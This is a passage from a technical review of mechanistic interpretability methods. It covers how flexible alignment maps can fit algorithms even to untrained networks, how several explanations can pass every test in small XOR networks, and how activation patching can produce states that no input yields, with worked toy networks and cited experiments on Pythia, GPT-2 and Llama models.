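The theorem covers only swaps, which use values taken from other runs, including runs that themselves contain swaps. Its counting argument doesn't extend to Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition, which also covers arbitrary values, because there are uncountably many of them. This limit matters little in practice, since researchers test swaps.

### Untrained networks as a control

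The theorem does not show whether gradient descent would find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any algorithm for the task, so a method that detects learned algorithms should give it a low score.

They began with the four-object task, in which a network outputs whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units each. They compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the units as they were and searched for the best groups of them. The linear map is a rotation, as in DAS. The third is a reversible network, made of steps that can be undone exactly. Each step computes a quantity from one half of the activations and adds it to the other half, so subtracting that quantity reverses the step. For each algorithm, they trained the maps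 on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

In a trained network, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier layers for the algorithms that compute equality, as they had in the original DAS experiments. With a reversible network as the map, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The layers that appear to hold these algorithms' variables therefore depend on the choice of map.

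In untrained networks, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Even for the best of five runs, this is far too high for a network with random weights. Such a network has not learned to compare two objects, so the map must have learned to do it.

Sutter and colleagues got a more extreme result with language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used indirect object identification, a task in which a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose between the two names. With a reversible network as the map, IIA at the middle layer was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size.

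Only the two larger models learn the task. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models fail it even when fully trained, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though somewhat less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models end up concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

Models that fail the task violate the theorem's last assumption, so their high scores need another explanation, which the construction suggests. The network's own answers constrain the map only on runs without a swap or with the same input as base and source. On all other runs, the builder can choose a vector that produces the desired output. An IIA calculated from swaps between different inputs can therefore be perfect even for a network that gets the original questions wrong. Reporting ordinary accuracy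 next to IIA would identify such a network, but not one that solves the task by another method.

### When the right algorithm is known

An untrained network shows whether a method finds an algorithm where there should be none. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether it can choose between two algorithms when the answer is known. The task involves three pairs of objects. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ say whether the first, second and third pair match. The correct output can be written in two ways:

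$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) \;=\; q \wedge (p \vee r)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". One algorithm stores $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$, and the other stores $q$ and $p \vee r$. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm, by rewarding it for producing that algorithm's outputs after swaps. Then they froze the networks and looked for both algorithms in each. In the second layer, which the training had targeted, the results were roughly these:

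| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA with a linear map | IIA with a reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r)$ | the same | 100% | near 100% |
| $(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r)$ | the rival | about 75% | near 100% |
| $q \wedge (p \vee r)$ | the same | 100% | 100% |
| $q \wedge (p \vee r)$ | the rival | about 65% | 100% |

The test identified the right algorithm both times with the linear map, but could not distinguish the two algorithms with the flexible map. This is probably the most useful of the experiments, because both networks solve the task and differ only in how they do it. It doesn't show that linear maps are right in general, because the training had placed the variables in fixed groups of units, which made the linear map's assumption true by design.

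### The algorithm that no map could fit

In the four-object task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object into its internal variable and computes everything else at the end. Its IIA stayed around 50% in the trained network with all three kinds of map, although the theorem seems to imply that a perfect IIA is possible.

They first checked whether the map had fitted its training data but generalised badly. It had not fitted the data, since IIA on the 1.28 million training swaps was no higher than 55%. When they trained on only 1,000 swaps, IIA on those swaps rose above 99%. They conclude that the reversible network was too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

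To see why the function was so hard to represent, they checked whether the network had lost the identity of the first object. No two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same activations, and ten repetitions gave the same result. The information was still there, but it was hard to extract because the network had mapped inputs that the task didn't require it to distinguish close together. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both equality relations were about 0.0003 apart, and the closest inputs that disagreed were about 0.015 apart.

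The map may plausibly have been too small, but fitting 1,000 yes-or-no answers takes only memorisation, so it doesn't show that a larger map would have succeeded on new swaps. The result suggests that a reversible network of ordinary size can't learn some of the theorem's maps, even with more than a million examples. A failed search may also mean only that training stopped too early. For an untrained Pythia model, the training loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped, so a researcher who stopped before the drop would have wrongly reported that no map existed.

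### Limiting the map

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with probing. A powerful enough probe can read almost anything from a network that loses no information, so a high score might mean that either the network or the probe had computed the quantity. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking how well the same probe could learn arbitrary labels. Others plotted accuracy against the probe's complexity, or measured how short a description of the labels the probe allowed. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of this settled the question. A flexible alignment map brings the problem to interventions too, because the map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Interventions were supposed to avoid the problem by testing what the network uses as well as what it contains.

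#### Testing on new inputs

One defence is that a map which exists in theory may be impossible to learn from limited data. The theorem doesn't establish whether a map trained on some inputs will work on others. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. Sutter and colleagues ran the 410-million-parameter model again with no names shared between training and testing. No map worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the reversible-network map still reached 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

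That is good evidence that held-out tests can catch a map that computes the algorithm itself. But the result for the same untrained model went from perfect to failure when the researchers tested on new names rather than only new sentences, and they have no rule for choosing in advance how to divide the data. A held-out test also assumes that the network encodes the variable in the same way for old and new inputs. A network that stored a separate code for every name would fail the test, even if the algorithm described it correctly.

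#### Allowing only linear maps

DAS with a linear map relies on each variable having its own directions in activation space, so that moving along them changes only that variable. If this assumption is wrong, DAS will miss variables that the network uses. This happens in small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences. The networks store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, so several positions share the same line and no rotation separates them.

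Researchers disagree about how often large models encode concepts non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several papers as strong evidence that language models encode some concepts this way, including one that finds numbers arranged along a helix. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that no pretrained large language model is known to realise a causal variable non-linearly. Part of the disagreement is over what "linear" means. Days of the week arranged in a circle look non-linear if a variable must be a single direction, but a linear map can isolate the plane that contains the circle.

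Even linear maps can also give spurious positive results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports linear maps that identify features the model does not use.

#### Trading accuracy against complexity

Researchers can learn more by measuring how complex a map must be before the algorithm fits than by reporting a single score for one kind of map. For the largest Pythia model, a reversible network with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only as training advanced, and the linear map came close only in the fully trained model. The model started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. So training seems to make it possible to find the variable with simpler maps.

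There is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the linear map is the right one here, because its score follows the model's performance, but they say they can't justify this formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even this map may have learned part of the task. Counting layers measures complexity relative to one family of maps, and it helps only if what is simple for the network is also simple for that family.

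#### Restricting what counts as an explanation

Philosophers debated a version of this problem decades ago. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that implementation is trivial if a system implements a program whenever some mapping takes the system's states to the program's states. David Chalmers answered that the parts of the system must correspond to parts of the computation and stand in the right causal relations, including in situations that never arise. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that these requirements do not rule out the new theorem's map. The map gives every variable its own coordinates, and every swap has the right effect.

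They define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and they illustrate the worry with a small circuit for the four-object task. One component, $D_1$, is true when the first pair matches. The other, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. If we define $B_2$ as true when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, then $B_2$ is true exactly when the second pair matches. The circuit therefore translates perfectly into one that compares each pair and then compares the results, even though no component compares the second pair separately.

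Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept such translations as implementations, even with no restriction on the class of translations. A translation lets anyone who has it control the system in the algorithm's terms, and they think a minimal notion of implementation need not require more. They set a stricter standard for explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training, and for this the algorithm's variables have to correspond to something "native" to the way the system works.

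If network A is given numbers larger than 9, algorithm 1, with $S$ read from $h_1$, still predicts every swap correctly, but the map for algorithm 3 has no entries for these inputs, so it predicts nothing. By their account, the network implements both algorithms on the original thousand inputs, but only algorithm 1 explains how it adds.

This seems right, but it depends on what counts as "native", and nobody has a way to test that except by trying new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps help predict how a model behaves on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. But Geiger and colleagues overstate how hard the bad maps are to find. They write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with reversible networks of several layers, which is true of the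 first-object algorithm but not of the equality algorithms or the language-model task.

Constraints could also come from a theory of the subject matter. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that linguistics can supply explicit, falsifiable constraints, for example from rules about sounds or sentence structure. This assumes that language models divide language up roughly as linguists do. Such constraints would reduce the number of algorithms worth testing, but an unrestricted map would still fit every one that remained, so they can't replace a limit on the map.

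No limit on the map guarantees that only one algorithm will fit. Network C in the first section passed every swap for two different algorithms, even though its units were read directly, without any transformation.

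## Exhaustive search in small networks: several algorithms pass every test

Network C is artificial, and perhaps only one algorithm would fit a trained network. Finding out requires testing every candidate, which is impossible for a language model but feasible for a network with a handful of neurons. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ran this search on small networks and found many explanations with perfect scores.

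### Trying every candidate

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example is the XOR of two inputs, which is 1 if they differ. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output, with 18 connections in total. There are 262,144 ways to keep some connections and delete the rest, few enough for a computer to check them all. With four neurons per hidden layer, there would be 268 million.

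An explanation in this setting consists of a formula built from logic gates such as AND and OR, and a claim about which neurons carry out which gate. Researchers can look for either one first.

Méloux and colleagues call one approach "where-then-what". Researchers first find a circuit, which is a part of the network that reproduces the output by itself, and then work out which logic gate each of its neurons computes. A circuit passes if it makes no errors, and an interpretation passes if its gates agree with the neurons' actual values. In the XOR network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 535.8 passing interpretations per circuit.

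The other order, "what-then-where", starts from a formula and looks for neurons that implement it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) works this way, and the test of a mapping is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). This search found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which assign a formula's gates to neurons and use no more neurons than necessary. Several formulas fitted the same network, and a single formula could fit it in several places.

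Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, which make sixteen base–source pairs. Méloux and colleagues tested them all, so too little data can't explain why several algorithms passed. They also matched gates to neurons without a learned network in between, so the result doesn't depend on the flexible maps in the previous section's theorem. They still found multiple algorithms when they tried larger networks, longer and shorter training, added noise, and training on several functions at once.

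The count may be higher because this version of IIA swaps only one variable at a time, so a formula could pass even if it would fail when two variables changed together. But stricter swaps would not always leave a single formula, as an example small enough to check by hand can show.

### Two ways to compute XOR in one network

Let network E have inputs $a$ and $b$ and these hidden layers:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 1 - a - b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ a + b - 1), \qquad h_3 = a$$

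$$g_1 = h_3 - h_2, \qquad g_2 = 1 - h_1 - h_3$$

The output is $y = g_1 + g_2$, and the network answers 1 if $y$ is above 0.5. (A third neuron in the second layer would make the shape the same as in the experiment, but it has no job here.)

| Input $(a, b)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
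| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Algorithm 4 checks whether the inputs match. It computes "neither input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and outputs 1 if both are false. Algorithm 5 checks whether the inputs differ. It computes "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", and outputs 1 if either is true. In network E, the variables of algorithm 4 are at $h_1$ and $h_2$, and those of algorithm 5 are at $g_1$ and $g_2$.

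Take $(1, 0)$ as the base and $(0, 0)$ as the source. Swapping $h_1$ makes "neither" true, so algorithm 4 predicts 0. The second layer becomes $(1, -1)$, $y$ is 0, and the network outputs 0. If we instead swap $g_1$, "only the first" becomes false, so algorithm 5 also predicts 0. The second layer is now $(0, 0)$, and the network again outputs 0.

The other pairs work too. Adding the two second-layer equations gives $y = 1 - h_1 - h_2$, which is above 0.5 only when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0, as algorithm 4 requires. The sum $g_1 + g_2$ is above 0.5 whenever at least one of them is 1, as algorithm 5 requires. Both algorithms have an IIA of 1 over all sixteen pairs, whether we swap their variables one at a time or together.

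Each algorithm describes network E perfectly at its own layer, but the obvious way of combining them, in which the network runs one and then the other, does not. The combined algorithm would compute "only the first" as "$a$ and not both", and "only the second" as "not neither and not $a$". This gives the right answer on all four inputs but fails the first swap above. With $a = 1$, "both" false and "neither" set to true, "only the first" is still true, so the combined algorithm predicts 1, but the network outputs 0.

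A different experiment, setting the neuron $h_3$ to 0 for every input, gives some reason to prefer algorithm 4. This neuron adds $a$ to $g_1$ and subtracts it from $g_2$, so it has no effect on the output. With $h_3$ set to 0, network E still answers correctly and algorithm 4 still describes it. But the input $(1, 0)$ now produces $(0, 1)$ in the second layer, which means "only the second" under algorithm 5. Algorithm 5's description of the second layer therefore depends on a signal that cancels out before the output, and its perfect IIA does not reveal this.

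### Which explanations conflict

Two explanations that pass every test must agree on the result of any test they share. Some differ only in wording. Suppose we relabel $h_2$ in network E as "not both", so that its 1 means false and its 0 means true. Algorithm 4 then becomes "not neither, and not both", with the same neurons and the same prediction for every swap. Méloux and colleagues list similar pairs among their perfectly aligned formulas. The formulas in each pair use the same neurons and differ only by De Morgan's laws, under which "not ($p$ or $q$)" equals "not $p$ and not $q$".

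Restatements of the same interpretation can greatly inflate the count. Swapping true and false at any of six hidden neurons would turn one interpretation into 64. Neurons also have real-valued activations, so each one needs a cut-off between false and true, and a neuron with four different values on the four inputs allows three cut-off points. The figure of 535.8 interpretations per circuit therefore does not imply hundreds of rival theories.

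Algorithms 4 and 5 are not restatements of each other, because no relabelling can translate the variables of either into those of the other. Algorithm 4's two variables take the same values on $(0, 1)$ as on $(1, 0)$, but different values on $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Algorithm 5's variables take different values on $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, but the same values on $(0, 0)$ as on $(1, 1)$.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formalizes this distinction by defining two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, "both" and "not both" are equivalent as long as the permitted translations include exchanging true and false, but algorithms 4 and 5 are not equivalent. If we remove the second layer of network E and compute $y = 1 - h_1 - h_2$ directly, the resulting network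 implements algorithm 4. It can't implement algorithm 5, because its hidden layer is identical for $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$.

In these terms, Méloux and colleagues found that the sets of networks implementing different algorithms overlap. Network E belongs to two different sets. The definition still needs a limit on alignment maps because of the previous section's theorem.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. Resemblance here means that a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. They call the resulting score congruity, and it is near 1 if the comparison doesn't distinguish the two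 models.

They tested congruity on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between models with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. In language models that had to identify an indirect object, congruity averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

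So the score can detect differences between algorithms, at least when someone knows which components are irrelevant. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took that information from published circuits. If a model has many equally good circuits, the choice of circuit could affect the variants and perhaps the score. A match also shows only that two models work alike, not how either of them works.

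### Ablation leaves more explanations standing

Many circuit searches use ablation, which means switching components off, usually by setting them to 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which swaps settle a question that ablation cannot.

Suppose a network copies its one-bit input $X$ into two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The candidate circuits are $A$ alone, $B$ alone, both, or neither. The usual test switches off everything outside the circuit and checks whether the output is still right. The empty circuit fails, but the other three pass, because either neuron alone is enough to produce the right output.

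Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. They are mirror images, so any rule that treats the two neurons alike also leaves them tied.

Now suppose the input is 0 and we set $A$ to 1, its value on the input 1. The network outputs 1. If only $B$ mattered, it would output 0, since $B$ is still 0. The same swap on $B$ rules out the circuit with $A$ alone, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons. More generally, adding queries can reduce but never increase the number of candidates that are correct on every query.

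The two methods can also disagree in a trained language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to 0 reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions hardly changed the preference, even though the first result suggests that they store the capital.

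This is because each of these neurons has nearly the same activation on every question. A typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed from the average over the other questions by only 0.12. The model relies on this steady signal, so setting it to 0 does damage, but on these questions the signal seems to contain no information about which city is right. The standard check against random neurons did not detect this.

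Only one circuit remains in the two-neuron example because the candidates differ only in which neurons matter. In the XOR experiment, Méloux and colleagues also had to choose between formulas, and several formulas passed every test that swapped a single variable.

### What to do with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues describe three ways to respond. Researchers could tighten the criteria, stop expecting a single explanation, or accept that several valid theories may always coexist, as they do in some other sciences.

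Giving up uniqueness is reasonable if the goal is prediction or control. For example, someone who wants network E to answer 0 on $(1, 0)$ can either make "neither" true or make "only the first" false. But it causes trouble when the situation changes in a way the tests did not cover. After the loss of $h_3$, algorithm 5 misdescribes the second layer, and anyone who monitored $g_1$ to detect "only the first" would get the wrong reading. Méloux and colleagues also think non-uniqueness is a problem if an explanation is supposed to provide understanding.

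Tighter criteria can help, as the comparison with ablation shows. Simplicity is less reliable because it can be hard to judge. Algorithms 4 and 5 each have two variables followed by a single step, so it isn't obvious which is simpler.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class when the evidence can't narrow it down to one explanation. For the two neurons, a researcher who had run only ablations should report that either neuron is enough, and that the tests don't show whether the network uses one or both. This recommendation seems right, and merging restatements of the same explanation would make such reports much shorter. But it is hard to follow in a large model, where nobody can list the whole class and a researcher can report only the alternatives that a search happened to find.

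Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't start from the view that explanations are tools. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. The XOR results don't refute this, because several explanations can tie for the best score on a well-defined measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that someone who believes in one true algorithm has the most reason to care about identifiability, because without it the evidence cannot single that algorithm out.

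### From XOR to language models

One tiny network refutes the claim that a perfect IIA guarantees a unique algorithm. It doesn't show how often several algorithms reach a perfect IIA in larger networks, and XOR makes this especially likely because it has only four inputs. Across four inputs, a true-or-false variable can follow only 16 patterns. Two of these are constant, and the other 14 form seven pairs that differ only by swapping true and false. With so few possible variables, two algorithms will often look alike. In the addition task, which had a thousand inputs, the wrong algorithm scored only 6.7% in network A.

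Larger networks also offer far more places to look, which tends to increase the number of algorithms that pass. They have too many candidates for a complete search, but researchers have found some of the same ambiguity with partial searches.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which looks like evidence of different mechanisms.

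Further tests pointed to a single mechanism. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common words showed that their internal representations were interchangeable. The search returned different circuits even when repeated with words of the same frequency, so it seems to pick one of many equally good versions.

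Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models where copying and recall relied on different components, the tests found the difference. This makes their negative result for the Pythia models fairly convincing, although the tests covered connections between whole components and could miss specialisation inside them.

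They also found that a common shortcut hides the problem. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections the search selected. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Yavuz searched exhaustively within small groups of neurons, using two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the country. This usually made the model rank "France" above "Paris". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in models from three families.

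The full group of neurons changed the preferred answer for 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is plain disruption, and the result doesn't show that "France" is stored twice.

The alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak, and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new cases. When the model is unsure, a small change to almost any relevant neurons might also be enough to change its answer. In the remaining nine strong-preference cases, every pair of successful subsets shared at least one neuron, but the search covered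 only the 12 selected neurons, so there could be alternatives elsewhere in the model.

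## Experiments on patched states that no input produces

Researchers can set any activation to any value, so they can put a network into states that no input produces. This can happen when they swap part of a layer, which mixes activations from two runs. The network still computes an output from such a state, but the output may depend on connections that do nothing in ordinary use. Swapping a whole layer avoids this problem, because the layer ends up exactly as the source input would have left it.

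Network A from the first section, whose hidden layer is $(a+b,\ c,\ b+c)$, has a mild form of this problem. With $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base and $(9, 9, 0)$ as the source, swapping $h_1$ gives $(18, 3, 5)$. An input that produced this state would need $b = 2$ and therefore $a = 16$, which isn't a digit. Over all pairs of inputs, 33% of the swaps at $h_1$ lead to a state that no input produces. They all still give the output that algorithm 1 predicts, because only the relation between $h_1$ and $h_3$ is abnormal, and the output doesn't use $h_3$.

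Natural activations are those that the unmodified network produces on some input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping single coordinates between natural activations always gives another natural activation only if the coordinates' values occur naturally in every combination. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc. Few networks are likely to meet the condition, so trying enough swaps will usually produce an activation that isn't natural. The same reasoning applies to DAS, which swaps blocks of rotated coordinates instead of single ones.

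### A unit that no input switches on

Grant and colleagues also built a small circuit in which leaving the natural states does real damage. Call it network F. Four activations feed three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75\,h_1 + 0.25\,h_2 + 0.5\,h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a score above 0 means class A. Only four states occur naturally, two for each class. The last row of the table comes from replacing the second coordinate of $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ with that of $(0, 1, 1, 0)$.

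| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, class A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, class A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, 1, 1, 0)$, after the swap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |

The third unit is inactive on every natural state, but after the swap it contributes half of the score. A researcher measuring $h_2$'s contribution to class A would find an increase of 1.75. Putting the same value of $h_2$ into $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives a natural state, where the increase is only 0.5.

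This swap is a variant of the example in the paper, which adds the average difference between the classes, $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$, to a class B state. Adding it to $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5)$, where $u_3$ is 0.5 and the other two units are 0. The network now answers A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that no input switches on. A score of 2.0 might look suspicious, but 0.5 doesn't, because one of the natural class A states has the same score.

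The hidden unit can also change the network's behavior in contexts that the experiment doesn't test. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, whose score depends on $u_3$ and on a separate context value. After the patch, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. On natural states, it answers C only when the value is above 1.25. Someone who tested the patch only at low context values would see the answer change from B to A and miss the lower threshold for C.

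### How far common methods stray

To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues compared natural and patched activations for three methods. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they added average differences and, separately, rebuilt activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes an activation with a small number of learned features. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they repeated an experiment with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable gets. They measured divergence mainly by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud have to move to form the other. For all three methods, the distance between natural and patched activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

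Three experiments are not a survey, but together with the proof they make it likely that such divergence is common. Grant and colleagues stress that the measurements do not show that any of the original conclusions was wrong. They call a divergence harmless to many claims if it makes no difference to what the rest of the network computes. Writing $\psi$ for that computation and $X$ for a set of states, they define the harmless changes as

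$$\{\,v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } X\,\}$$

Changing $h_3$ in network A is harmless in this sense. A harmful ("pernicious") divergence activates a hidden pathway, like $u_3$ in network F, or causes a change that appears only in other contexts. Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A divergence that doesn't affect the output can still alter the intermediate steps, which matters if the claim is about those steps.

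They have no general test for whether a divergence is harmful, and simple rules can mislead. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation if its distance from the natural average, scaled by the natural spread, is more than 2. It then labels the divergence harmful if the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect. But a successful patch is supposed to have a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish a hidden pathway from the usual one. The distance threshold also looks too low, because natural vectors with a bell-shaped distribution in 64 dimensions typically lie about 8 units from their average.

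*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a more useful check, on the language model Gemma 3. The interventions moved the activations about equally far at two neighbouring positions in the text but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the result. Patched activations also had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. This is weaker evidence, because 95% of natural pairs already scored at least 0.997, which leaves the measure little room to reveal a problem.

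### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

To fix this, Grant and colleagues propose giving DAS a natural state as a target. Suppose a swap should leave network A with $S = 9$ and $c = 3$. The input $(7, 2, 3)$ has those values, so its hidden state can serve as the target. Their "counterfactual latent" loss penalises the distance and the angle between the patched state and the target. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding a small amount of this loss reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

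They also tested the new loss on artificial data with ten classes, two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. Ordinary DAS gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 and an IIA of 0.997, while training on the new loss alone gave 0.007 and 0.9988. The new loss also did better when they fitted the alignment map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, the divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the unfamiliar classes. Those runs used three combinations of losses, though, so the choice of loss may explain part of the link.

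A weakness of the method is that a target built from natural states isn't necessarily natural itself. When several natural states have the right values, the target can be their average. In network F, the average of the two class A states is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 0)$, which gives a score of 0, so the network would put it in class B. In the large model, Grant and colleagues avoided this problem by generating a suitable input for each swap. They also warn that a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not exclude them.

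Another approach is to choose parts of the activation that mix well. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the activation space into parts that depend on each other as little as possible, so values from different runs should combine more freely, as in the condition for safe mixing. This can't work perfectly for variables that the task makes dependent on each other.

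### The earlier dispute over dormant directions

Two years earlier, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already warned about hidden pathways, arguing that DAS can create a variable instead of finding one. They describe a disconnected direction in activation space, which varies between inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which could change the output but hardly varies between inputs. Swapping along the diagonal between them uses the variation in the disconnected direction to push the activation along the dormant one.

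Their toy network, G, copies a number $x$. Its hidden layer is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Replacing $h_3$ with its source value gives $(1, 0, 5)$, for an output of 5. Replacing only the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, also for an output of 5. But the output does not depend on $h_1$. And no input produces $(3, 2, 1)$, because $h_2$ is 0 on every input.

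Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the two-name task from the tests on untrained language models. The variable was again the order of the names. Earlier researchers had found that the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0) contributes little to this task, but DAS still found a direction there. The table compares that direction with one in the running total that later layers read. A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average.

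| What the researchers swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

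(For the running total, "disconnected" means not read by three attention heads that are important for the task.) The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the one in the running total is real. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layer had learned to represent the order of the names.

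Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a good representation will usually extend into directions that do not affect the output. In network G, even the accepted direction, $h_3$, has such a part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. With only the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, the swap raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. Wu, Geiger and colleagues say that by this test the accepted direction would also be an illusion.

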